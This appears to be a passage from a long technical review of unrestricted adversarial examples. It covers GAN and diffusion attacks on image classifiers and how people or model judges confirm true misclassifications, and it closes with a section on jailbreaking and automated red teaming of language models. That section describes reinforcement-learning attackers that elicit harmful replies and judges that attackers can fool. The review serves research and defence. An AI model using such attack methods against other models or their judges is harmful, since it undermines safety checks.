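| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The second column and the last two have different denominators, so 88.8% and 5.8% are not error rates for the same task. The second certified defence comes with a proof that for 94.2% of dataset images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause an error, so at most 5.8% can fail. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of each digit, all of which the classifier misread, and people gave the intended label to 88.8% of them. The generator failed on the remaining 11.2%, where people saw some other digit or none.

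The 88.8% measures how often the examples that fooled the classifier were valid. It doesn't measure how often the classifier misclassifies generated digits in general, because the sample includes only digits it misclassified. The certificate still holds, as Song and colleagues point out, because it never covered new digits. The experiment does show that valid examples that the classifier gets wrong are easy to find outside the certified balls.

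The rate varied widely between digits. Against the second certified defence, people accepted 96.3% of the intended 8s but only 57.3% of the intended 1s. A 1 is often a single stroke, so there may be few ways to change it and keep it recognisable.

PGD can also defeat the certified classifiers with a larger ε, but its pictures then look more artificial than the generated ones. Song and colleagues raised ε to 0.31 against the first defence and 0.2 against the second, which gave PGD success rates similar to those of the generated pictures. They then paired each adversarial picture with a real one and asked people to pick out the artificial one. People identified the PGD pictures 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated pictures 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The rates for the generated pictures were still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

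Most of the errors were specific to the classifier under attack. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and that people had accepted. An ordinary network of a different design classified 92.7% correctly, and the second certified classifier 84.3%. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered those figures to 73.8% and 63.0%. Much of the attack's ability to fool other networks therefore came from the noise, which is a perturbation, though one applied to a new picture.

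### Fine-tuning the generator

Song and colleagues kept their generator fixed during the attack. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, continued training the generator against the target classifier, so that new random codes would usually produce pictures that fool the classifier. They also widened the definition slightly by accepting unrealistic-looking pictures as long as people can recognise their class.

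Their attack adds a second loss to the ordinary GAN loss. For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, it is

l_attack = f(x)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x)_c

where f(x)_c is the classifier's score for class c. This is the lead of the intended class over the runner-up, and it becomes negative when the classifier errs.

Adding the two losses failed. Dunn and colleagues compared the directions in which the two losses would move the generator's parameters, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. For two random directions in so many dimensions, the cosine would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.001. When the researchers trained a generator from random parameters, the cosine drifted towards −1, so each step that made the pictures more deceptive tended to make them less realistic.

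They managed the conflict in three ways. First, they trained the GAN normally and added the attack loss only once it produced good digits, after which the two directions conflicted much less.

Second, they combined the losses so that neither kept pulling once it was low enough. They passed each loss through a function s and multiplied the results:

s(l) = 1 + eˡ if l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise

If the intended class leads by 3, cutting the lead to 2 reduces s from 5 to 4. If it trails by 3, widening the gap to 4 reduces s only from 1.05 to 1.02. Making a misclassified digit more misleading therefore lowers s very little, so realism can take priority.

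Third, they used this combined loss on only a random fraction of training steps and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. When they used the combined loss at every step, almost all the pictures fooled the classifier but looked unrealistic. An attacker can adjust the fraction to balance deception against realism.

Dunn and colleagues tested the method on MNIST against a certified classifier with the same 94.2% guarantee at 0.1. People gave the intended label to 80% of the generated pictures that the classifier got wrong. An ordinary GAN without fine-tuning also occasionally produced digits that the classifier got wrong, but people gave the intended label to only 66% of those. A raw misclassification rate can therefore be misleading, because many of the errors are on badly drawn digits and aren't evidence of a fault in the classifier. When asked to find the one generated digit among ten, people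 missed the attack's digit about half the time, compared with the 90% expected if the imitations were perfect.

To check that the generator was not reproducing slightly altered training digits, they chose ten adversarial pictures that looked similar to the training set and measured the distance to the nearest training image:

| Norm | Nearest training image | Typical limit in perturbation studies |
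|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 508 pixels | under 40 pixels |
| ℓ2 | 3.28 | about 1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.838 | about 0.1 |

An attack that started from training images and kept to the usual perturbation limits could not have produced these digits. But their large ℓ∞ distance from the training images doesn't mean they are unusual, because moving a stroke by one pixel can turn a white pixel black.

A fine-tuned generator produces each new example in a single pass, whereas Song and colleagues' search takes 100 to 500 rounds of optimisation per picture. Dunn and colleagues put the difference in speed at 400 to 2,000 times. They also fine-tuned BigGAN, a large published GAN, against an ImageNet classifier. Within 40 training steps, the classifier mislabelled more than 99% of its pictures. Making the classifier give one chosen wrong label was harder, and typically took about 100 steps to succeed on more than 10%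 of pictures. However, a standard automatic score of picture quality fell from 70 to 12, and people checked only the MNIST digits, so nobody knows how many of the ImageNet pictures still showed the intended object.

### Controlling what the generator changes

A small change to a GAN's latent code can alter the whole picture. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues gained finer control in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) by using StyleGAN, a GAN that controls a picture's main features with style variables and its random fine details with separate noise variables. The style variables act at successive layers. In pictures of bedrooms, the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the bottom layers colours and materials.

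The attack generates a picture, then changes the generator's style or noise variables in small signed gradient steps until the classifier errs. PGD takes similar steps, but it changes the pixels directly and limits how far they can move, whereas this attack sets no pixel limit. The attacker can change only the viewpoint or only the colours by restricting the search to certain layers. On LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes and objects, fooling the classifier took an average of 6.8 steps with the style variables and 3.7 with the noise variables.

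Generated pictures had improved a great deal since Song and colleagues' digits. Majority votes of three workers matched the intended label for 98.7% of the style-based pictures and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. People shown single pictures judged 70.8% of the style-based ones real, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's pictures without any attack, so nearly all the remaining artificiality came from the generator. The labels of some face pictures are more doubtful. The classifier distinguished men from women, and some attacks removed a man's beard or made a woman's features more masculine, which changes evidence that people would also use. The workers checked labels only for the LSUN pictures.

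The attack also worked against randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues' certified defence. A smoothed ImageNet classifier was 63.1% accurate on unattacked pictures, 37.8% on the noise-based attacks and 21.7% on the style-based ones. Style changes can far exceed the small ℓ2 radius that the defence's certificate covers.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image over many steps, and an attacker can intervene at each one. Developers already use a similar method, classifier guidance, to generate images of a chosen class. At each step, they adjust the unfinished image slightly to raise a classifier's confidence in that class.

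AdvDiff, a method from 2024, turns this against the classifier. The attacker gives the diffusion model the true class as its condition, then follows each denoising step with a small move towards a wrong label:

xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ + s · ∇ log f(y_wrong | xₜ₋₁)

The strength s sets the balance between fooling the classifier and keeping the image realistic. If the class is "canoe" and the wrong label is "sandbar", denoising makes the picture a better canoe, while the added gradient steers it towards canoes that the classifier is more likely to label "sandbar". AdvDiff also uses the classifier to guide the choice of initial noise, according to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of such attacks (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026).

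In the early steps, the picture is still mostly noise. The target classifier was never trained on such pictures, so its gradient means little. Bouras and colleagues therefore begin the attack only after the diffusion model has laid out the road scene. Their target labels every pixel of a LiDAR image, in which each pixel records the distance to a surface around a car. They also generate a second scene from the same initial noise without the attack, so any difference between the two must come from the attack.

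Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start the attack earlier. At each step, they take up to four large denoising steps ahead to get a rough forecast of the finished picture. They compute the classifier's loss on this forecast and use the gradient of that loss to adjust the current noisy picture, then return to normal small steps. In one comparison, attacks fooled classifiers 43.3% of the time without the forecast and 60.1% of the time with a four-step forecast.

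An attacker can also change the text condition instead of the denoising steps. A text-to-image model converts a prompt into a list of vectors, which influence every denoising step. SD-NAE searches for altered vectors that make the model produce a picture the classifier gets wrong. The altered vectors need not correspond to any sentence.

Hu and colleagues point out that this approach can fool the diffusion model instead of the classifier, because the search runs through both. The altered condition may no longer produce the object in the original prompt, in which case the classifier is right to reject the label. They therefore required every method to supply a matching picture made without the attack. They considered only the pairs whose matching picture was classified correctly, and measured success as the share of these whose adversarial picture was misclassified. The matching pictures replaced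 human judges, so the results depend on both pictures in a pair showing the same thing.

The table shows results for attacks computed against one classifier, ResNet50. The results are averaged over six classifiers, including ResNet50. "Broader category" counts only serious mistakes, so an attack that makes a classifier mistake a great white shark for a tiger shark is not a success. The last column measures how similar the paired pictures are, with 1 meaning identical.

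| Method | Adjusts | Wrong label | Wrong broader category | Similarity of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | denoising steps | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| SD-NAE | text condition | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.43 |
| Hu and colleagues | denoising steps, with forecast | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.96 |

SD-NAE's low similarity may mean that the content changed, though showing the same canoe from another side would also lower it. AdvDiff's poor results depend on the classifier its images were generated against. With ConvNeXt in place of ResNet50, AdvDiff produced wrong labels 44.4% of the time, but the similarity fell to 0.31. Hu and colleagues' own method reached 75.8% in that setting.

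They also produced the first three-dimensional objects of this kind from text alone. The attack adjusts an object's surface and fine shape so that a classifier misreads it from many camera angles. Without the attack, the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the objects, and the attack succeeded on 92.2% of those. The low recognition rate means that current three-dimensional generators are a large part of the problem.

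### Starting from noise or from a photograph

The strongest recent results come from methods that start with an existing photograph. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the diffusion process backwards on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to find a partly noisy version from which the model could rebuild it. They went back only 5 of the model's 20 steps, then denoised the picture again while adjusting it at every step. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's parameters, only the probabilities it returns for up to 720 trial pictures per photograph.

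This attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which computed images on one classifier and tested them on the others, reduced it to 17.7%. Adversarial training gave little protection, as the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks fell from 83.2% to 9.6%.

Chen and colleagues made the attack stronger by pushing each denoising step towards the class that the classifier currently ranked second, which reduced average accuracy to 6.1%. But this push can introduce visible features of the second class, so some of the supposed errors may be correct labels for the altered picture. A gentler version changes the text condition. It tries small random changes to the prompt's vectors, checks which ones raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, and moves the vectors accordingly. A ResNet-50 was 67.9% accurate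 when only the text condition was changed, 20.8% when only the picture was adjusted, and 13.9% when both were.

Researchers call many of these attacks unrestricted because they set no limit on pixel changes. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes its attack as unrestricted, yet the attack perturbs the noisy version of a clean photograph and penalises visible differences from the original. Attacks computed on one classifier fooled the others between 43% and 65% of the time, slightly more often than earlier diffusion attacks. Without any attack, 10.6% of the photographs were misclassified. At least seven of the 18 diffusion-based attacks on image models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey edit an existing photograph or face.

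| Method | Starts from | Adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | random code and a class | the code, optionally with pixel noise |
| Dunn and colleagues | random code and a class | the generator's parameters |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | random code or a real photograph | style and noise variables |
| AdvDiff | noise and a class | initial noise and denoising steps |
| SD-NAE | noise and a prompt | the text condition |
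| Hu and colleagues | noise and a prompt | denoising steps |
| Bouras and colleagues | noise and a map of labels | later denoising steps |
| Chen and colleagues | a real photograph | denoising steps, optionally the text condition |
| Pan and colleagues | a real photograph | one partly denoised version |

The starting point determines what an adversarial input takes from a dataset. A photograph fixes the object, its pose and usually the background, while a generator that starts from noise creates all three. Bouras and colleagues' method falls in between, because it starts from new noise but places the road and cars using a map from a recorded scene.

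Each search that starts from noise still stays close to one new sample. Song and colleagues penalise codes that move far from the initial random code, and Hu and colleagues limit the distance between the adversarial picture and its matching picture. The variety comes from drawing many samples.

NatADiff, a method from 2025, starts from noise with a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the eleven classifiers were 34.3% accurate on NatADiff's pictures and 12.1% accurate on those from the team's own attack, which starts from photographs. But the team's attack queried each target classifier hundreds of times per picture, whereas NatADiff generated its pictures using other classifiers. The evidence therefore doesn't show that photographs are inherently better starting points for fooling classifiers.

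### What generators leave out

A generator learns from a dataset, so it has the same gaps. Song and colleagues' MNIST generator can draw digits in handwriting that nobody has used, but it won't produce a 7 made of tape on a brick wall. The attack can search only the images the generator can produce, and most of these are close to the data.

Poursaeed and colleagues found indirect evidence of this closeness when they added their adversarial pictures to a classifier's training data. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, as extra data of the same kind might be expected to achieve. When they added pictures from Song and colleagues' attack instead, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because Poursaeed and colleagues used only those of their own pictures that had fooled the classifier quickly, to avoid unrealistic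 ones.

Generators can also omit things that their training data contain. Suppose one in 200 of the 7s in a dataset has a crossbar. A GAN that never draws the crossbar can still match the other 199, and detecting the omission would improve the discriminator's performance very little. This is called mode dropping. It removes rare kinds of picture first, and these may be the ones that a classifier has had too few examples of to learn. A high success rate doesn't rule out such omissions, because it is calculated only from the pictures that the generator produced.

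Diffusion models learn to remove noise from every training picture, which makes them less likely to omit rare kinds of picture entirely, but a prompt still pushes their output towards typical scenes. Hu and colleagues found the backgrounds too uniform, so they weakened the prompt's influence near the edges of the picture, where the object usually isn't, and the backgrounds became more varied. This raised the attack's success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% under a tight limit on the attack, but made no difference under a loose one.

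The search for errors narrows the range further. Dunn and colleagues' attack loss doesn't reward a generator for finding different mistakes, so it can keep producing the few that work. When they retrained a classifier on the pictures that had fooled it, a newly fine-tuned generator found others, so the first generator had evidently missed many. They also found no 0s that the classifier classified as 1s, after up to 100 seconds of generation. The experiment can't show whether no recognisable 0 has that effect on this classifier or the generator couldn't draw one.

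Text-to-image models are trained on far more kinds of picture than any digit generator, but the attacker has to prompt for that variety. Hu and colleagues used a fixed template, such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and made six pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Those prompts will rarely yield a crayon drawing or a canoe half hidden under a tarpaulin, though an attacker who thought of such cases could write prompts for them.

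## How can anyone tell that a newly generated input is truly misclassified?

If someone prompts a generator for a picture of a canoe and a classifier labels the result "sandbar", either the classifier has misclassified a canoe or the generator has produced a picture of a sandbar. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide what the picture shows.

Suppose an attacker generates 2,000 pictures, and the classifier's answer differs from the intended class on 1,000 of them. People look at those 1,000 and see the intended class in 600. The confirmed success rate is therefore 30%, whereas counting all 1,000 as errors would give 50%. The other 400 pictures may clearly show another class, in which case the classifier may be right, or they may show nothing recognisable, in which case there is no right answer. A developer who trained the classifier on all 1,000 under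 their intended labels would be including 400 false labels.

To calculate a third number, the classifier's error rate, people must also look at the 1,000 pictures that the classifier seemed to get right. If they see the intended class in 900 of those, then 1,500 pictures show what the attacker intended, and the classifier misclassified 600 of them, or 40%.

### When a small change alters the true label

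Small-perturbation studies avoid this work by copying the original picture's label, but the copied label can be wrong too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built pictures that exploit this. They start from a correctly classified picture x and look for an x* that satisfies

f(x*) = f(x), o(x*) ≠ o(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

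where f is the classifier and o gives the true label. The picture now shows something else, but the classifier's answer stays the same, so it is wrong. They call x* an invariance adversarial example. A standard robustness test would count it in the classifier's favour, because the answer still matches the copied label.

The attack needs no access to the classifier. Given an MNIST 8, it takes training digits of other classes, slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, and finds the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. Under ℓ∞, it then moves every pixel of the 8 towards the 3 by at most ε. Under ℓ0, it groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries changing different combinations of clusters. Erasing the strokes that close the 8 may be enough to make a 3, so the attack can leave the other pixels unchanged. A GAN scores how closely each candidate resembles a real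 digit.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits:

| Attack | Size of change | Digits whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| ℓ∞, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
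| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified classifier on the digits altered by up to 0.4 per pixel. For 87% of the original test digits, the classifier was correct and provably would not change its answer under any alteration of that size. It kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even when the alteration has changed the correct answer.

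Robust training seems to make this failure more common. Of the 21 automated digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on a third and an adversarially trained one on none. The size of that gap depends on the undefended network. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), found that its undefended network also agreed with people on none. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with the same design and increasing ε. Those trained with a larger ε agreed with people less often.

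The ε-ball excludes some changes that keep an image's label and includes some that alter it. It excludes a one-pixel sideways shift of a digit, which keeps the label, but at ε = 0.4 it includes changes that turn most digits into other digits. The same problem occurs with photographs, where Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

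A better measure of distance would have to place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had one could classify every new picture correctly by taking a single example of each class and using the label of the nearest example.

These results come from MNIST, where the standard perturbation limits are unusually large. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably misled people. Copied labels are probably more reliable at 8/255, though Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that some are still wrong.

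### How many reported errors do people confirm?

Software testers have studied this problem with test generators, programs that produce inputs to expose a classifier's faults. Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five of them in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Each generator had to produce 100 misclassified 5s for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and four of the five also produced 20 misclassified pizzas for ImageNet. Two people labelled each picture. Riccio and Tonella called a picture valid if both could assign it some class from the task, then checked whether that class was the intended one.

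Valid pictures often had the wrong label. On SVHN, 90% of the pictures from Sinvad, a generator that randomly changes the latent code of a generative model, were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. Excluding the pictures on which the two people disagreed leaves about six confirmed errors out of 100. Across all five generators, on average 38% of valid SVHN pictures kept their label. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to existing pictures, kept the label on 99% of valid MNIST digits but only 50% of valid SVHN ones. SVHN pictures are blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people might have disputed some of the labels even before DLFuzz added noise.

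Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then reconstructs it. A VAE is good at reconstructing pictures that resemble its training data, so the checks reject any picture it reconstructs badly. The checks matched people's judgements of validity 78% of the time on average. Because people accepted most of the pictures, a check that accepted everything would have matched them more often, about 88% of the time by the same averaging.

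The checks wrongly accepted some pictures and wrongly rejected others. On ImageNet, they accepted every picture, including the six that people rejected. On MNIST, where one generator lightened or blotted parts of the picture, one check accepted all 18 of that generator's digits that people found unrecognisable and rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read, probably because MNIST backgrounds are always black. Neither check tests whether a picture shows the intended class.

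Diffusion models have not removed the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, started from generated pictures that a classifier got right, then mutated and combined their latent codes until its answer changed. They recruited 364 people, two for each picture. For the diffusion model, the results from the smaller and larger mutations add up as follows:

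| Task | Reported errors | Valid pictures | Valid with the intended label | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 131 | 55 | 18 | 14% |
| SVHN | 161 | 48 | 19 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 165 | 101 | 66 | 40% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 173 | 161 | 85 | 49% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 144 | 143 | 128 | 89% |
| All | 774 | 508 | 316 | 41% |

The same totals give 29% for GANs and 33% for VAEs. The diffusion model was originally trained on colour pictures, which may explain its poor results on grey digits. Maryam and colleagues also weakened the prompt's influence during the search to get more varied pictures, and as a result some pictures probably no longer belonged to the intended class.

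Two methods with the same uncorrected score can differ in how many of their inputs are truly misclassified. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, tested their own method, HyNeA, against GIFTbench, an earlier diffusion method. Both changed the ImageNet classifiers' answers every time, but people still saw the intended object in 79% of HyNeA's pictures and 46% of GIFTbench's. The figure was 29% for Mimicry, a GAN method that blends the codes of two classes. The study had only 20 usable respondents, who agreed with one another only moderately, and the GIFTbench figure comes from just four pictures.

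Some attacks preserve the true class more reliably. *NatADiff* (2025) reports that 22 people shown 60 of its diffusion-generated images saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class the attack targeted in 7%, and neither in 2%. *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits existing photographs, reports that only one of 300 edited images no longer matched its label. However, those 300 were a random sample of all the edits, including ones the classifier got right. Mismatched labels are likely to be more common among the apparent errors, because if an edit changes the object itself, a classifier that correctly identifies the new object is counted as wrong.

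Keeping the generator close to typical pictures also helps. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people confirmed 11 of 25 apparent MNIST errors, or 44%. When the method moved the latent codes closer to their typical values, the rate rose to 80%. This probably reduces coverage, because the method searches fewer of the unusual pictures that the generator can make.

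Many studies ask people whether a picture looks authentic rather than what it shows. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people could easily tell pictures altered by unrestricted attacks from authentic ones. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged 19% of the attacked pictures to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. These results matter if the attacker has to avoid suspicion, but they don't validate the label, because a picture can show the right or the wrong animal regardless of how authentic it looks.

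### What the available judges cost and miss

| Judge | Cost | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | several people per picture | ambiguous pictures that most people read the same wrong way |
| Unanimous vote | the same, plus new pictures to replace the discarded ones | few false labels, but it discards hard pictures that the classifier may also get wrong |
| Second model | computing time, and people to check the judge | mistakes that the judge shares with the classifier |
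| Disagreement between models | running several models, and people for the disputed inputs | mistakes that all the models make |

Suppose five people each have an independent 90% chance of labelling a picture correctly. Their majority is right 99% of the time, but all five are right only 59% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would discard about two-fifths of the pictures but almost never accept a false label. In practice people's mistakes are not independent, because many people tend to misread an ambiguous picture in the same way.

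The way people's votes are counted can change a study's main result. Jacobsen and colleagues found that at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 ℓ0 digits and 14 of the 100 ℓ∞ digits. Their summary table gives 55 and 21, apparently by counting whichever label was most common. Tramèr and colleagues report 55% and 21%, probably also using the most common label, although their paper describes the 70% threshold.

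Requiring people to agree can also make a generator look better than it is. Riccio and Tonella calculated validity only from pictures on which both people agreed, which excluded between 24% and 32% of each generator's SVHN pictures. On ImageNet, people agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 pictures and found six of those valid, so its reported validity is 60% even though people confirmed only 30% of its pictures as valid. Unanimity is more useful for deciding which pictures may count against a classifier, and the organisers of a contest on telling birds from bicycles used it for this.

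Human checking is practical if the aim is only to estimate a rate. With 200 randomly chosen pictures and a true rate of 60%, the estimate will usually be within seven percentage points of the true rate. Having five people check each picture would require 1,000 judgements. A training set takes more work because every picture in it needs a label. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) has people label only selected pictures, then trains a program on those labels to judge the rest.

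A general-purpose model that can read pictures is a cheaper judge, and often a good one. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a model checked whether generated pictures met their requirements and agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. But on 117 questions that depended on specific evidence in the picture, agreement was 68% when the model answered directly and 92% when it had to ground its answer in that evidence. Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four models with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. Model judgements of text can differ from people's too. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), people counted 80% of 50 attacks on a model as successful, while a model judge counted 72%.

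Even a judge that is 95% accurate may not be enough when real errors are rare. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 apparent errors are real, about the rate for Sinvad on SVHN, and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It will accept 57 real errors and 47 false ones, so nearly half of the errors it accepts will be false. If 600 of the 1,000 were real, it would accept 570 real errors and only 20 false ones. Both calculations assume that the judge does as well on attacks as on ordinary generated pictures. Neither *GenOlympiad* nor *Order Is Not Layout* tested this, and a picture made to fool one model may fool the judge too.

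Comparing models with each other removes the need to trust any one of them. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for pairs of sentences on which two language models disagreed about which sentence was more likely. At least one model must be wrong about each pair, so the search needs no human labels until the end, when people judge which model was right.

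Golan and colleagues tested nine models this way, with 100 participants. On randomly paired sentences from Reddit, the models predicted people's choices about equally well. On pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them, the models' accuracy differed clearly, and GPT-2 did best overall. The researchers also created new sentences by replacing words so that one model's probability fell while another's stayed at least as high. For example, they changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 rated the new sentence much less likely than the original, but ELECTRA did not. People generally preferred the original sentences, so even the strongest models had failed to assign lower probabilities to changed sentences that people rejected.

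The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for image classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a share d of recognisable pictures, and their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

because every disagreement includes at least one error. If they disagree on 300 of 1,000 pictures, at least one of them has misread 150 or more. The bound doesn't show which one, and with more than two classes both may be wrong about the same picture. It also applies only to pictures that have a true label, so people still have to remove the unrecognisable ones. Errors that both classifiers make in the same way never appear as disagreements, and Golan and colleagues leave the search for failures common to all models to future work.

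## What counts as a varied set of attacks on a language model?

Whether an image classifier's label is wrong depends on the picture, but many of the rules that developers set for language models apply to every input. A language model writes text in response to a prompt, which can be any text that a user supplies. If the rule is "never explain how to build this weapon", an attack works whenever the model gives the explanation, whether the prompt was a plain question, a long story or a string of gibberish. Researchers call such an attack a jailbreak.

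Unlike a perturbed picture, a jailbreak has no original label to keep. The attacker therefore doesn't need to start from an existing prompt, and the jailbreak's distance from one means little.

Some text tasks still resemble image classification, in that the right answer depends on the input. For example, Nie and colleagues collected statements whose right answers depended on a passage. The same is true of harmless requests, where the right response depends on the prompt. Developers have to check that their model answers these as well as obeying prohibitions, because a model that refused every request would obey every prohibition.

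### Attacks without a bound

Javier Rando and colleagues argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, search for and score than attacks on image classifiers. Resistance to small perturbations gave researchers a shared minimum standard for image classifiers, and language models have no equivalent. Researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or delete some of its parameters. "Harmful" has no formal definition. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage may obtain forbidden words without exposing any new weakness, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

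The search is harder because text consists of separate symbols. An attacker can't change a word by 0.01, as they could a pixel's brightness, so gradients are a poor guide. Harm also has no loss function, so attackers often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. *Position* describes such searches as close to random and concludes that people still find worse failures than programs do. But automated attackers have become very effective on average. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one that obtained harmful replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for about 90% of test requests, in conversations of up to five turns, though they did not compare it with human experts.

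Another language model usually scores each attack by judging whether the reply is harmful. *Position* lists several problems with such judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the target. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will miss the same failures, and the defence may get a nearly perfect score despite them. People without specialist knowledge aren't reliable judges either, since they can't tell, for example, whether instructions for a bomb would work.

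The choice of judge can change the number of attacks counted as successful several-fold. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 harmful behaviours. One judge counted 66 successes covering 41 behaviours, and another counted 8 covering 7. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automated judge accepted every prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

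*Position* also argues that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can assemble it from questions that look harmless one at a time. This is its reply to the view that jailbreaks are the easier problem because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not find the right answer to every input. Researchers could still bound the problem, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. That would make defences easier to compare, but the limit would be arbitrary.

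### Red teaming as a search

Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. An attacker model writes a prompt x, the target model replies with y, and a classifier estimates the probability r(x, y) that the reply is harmful.

The simplest search is to sample a great many prompts. Perez and colleagues had the attacker write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Only 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, but that was still 18,444 failures. They then tried to raise the rate by showing the attacker earlier successes as examples, by fine-tuning it on those successes, and by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The reinforcement learner's main aim was

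max over π of E[ r(x, y) ]

where π is the attacker's probability distribution over prompts and E is the average over prompts drawn from it and the replies they receive.

With reinforcement learning, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. A more cautious setting produced questions about as effective and varied as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset. *No Offense Taken* (2023), a small replication, found a similar trade-off. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies to 69%, from 15% when the attacker only saw examples, but the questions also shared many more phrases with one another.

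### Why rewarding success produces copies

Suppose an attacker has found two unrelated attacks, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. If it uses the first with probability p, its expected success rate is 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. An attacker that maximises success therefore never uses the second attack, although a defender would want to know about both. If the two were equally good, every mixture would have the same expected success rate, and training would tend to reinforce whichever attack the attacker found first.

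Most methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best attacker under this penalty is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

where R(x) is the expected reward for prompt x. If the original model was equally likely to write either attack, then at β = 0.1 the better one becomes e¹, or 2.7, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 it becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. A large β preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried several values and found none that gave both variety and success. Making the attacker's choice of words more random helped, but not enough.

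The problem persists in newer methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same request. If an attack earns reward rᵢ, and the group has mean reward r̄ and standard deviation σ, the update depends on

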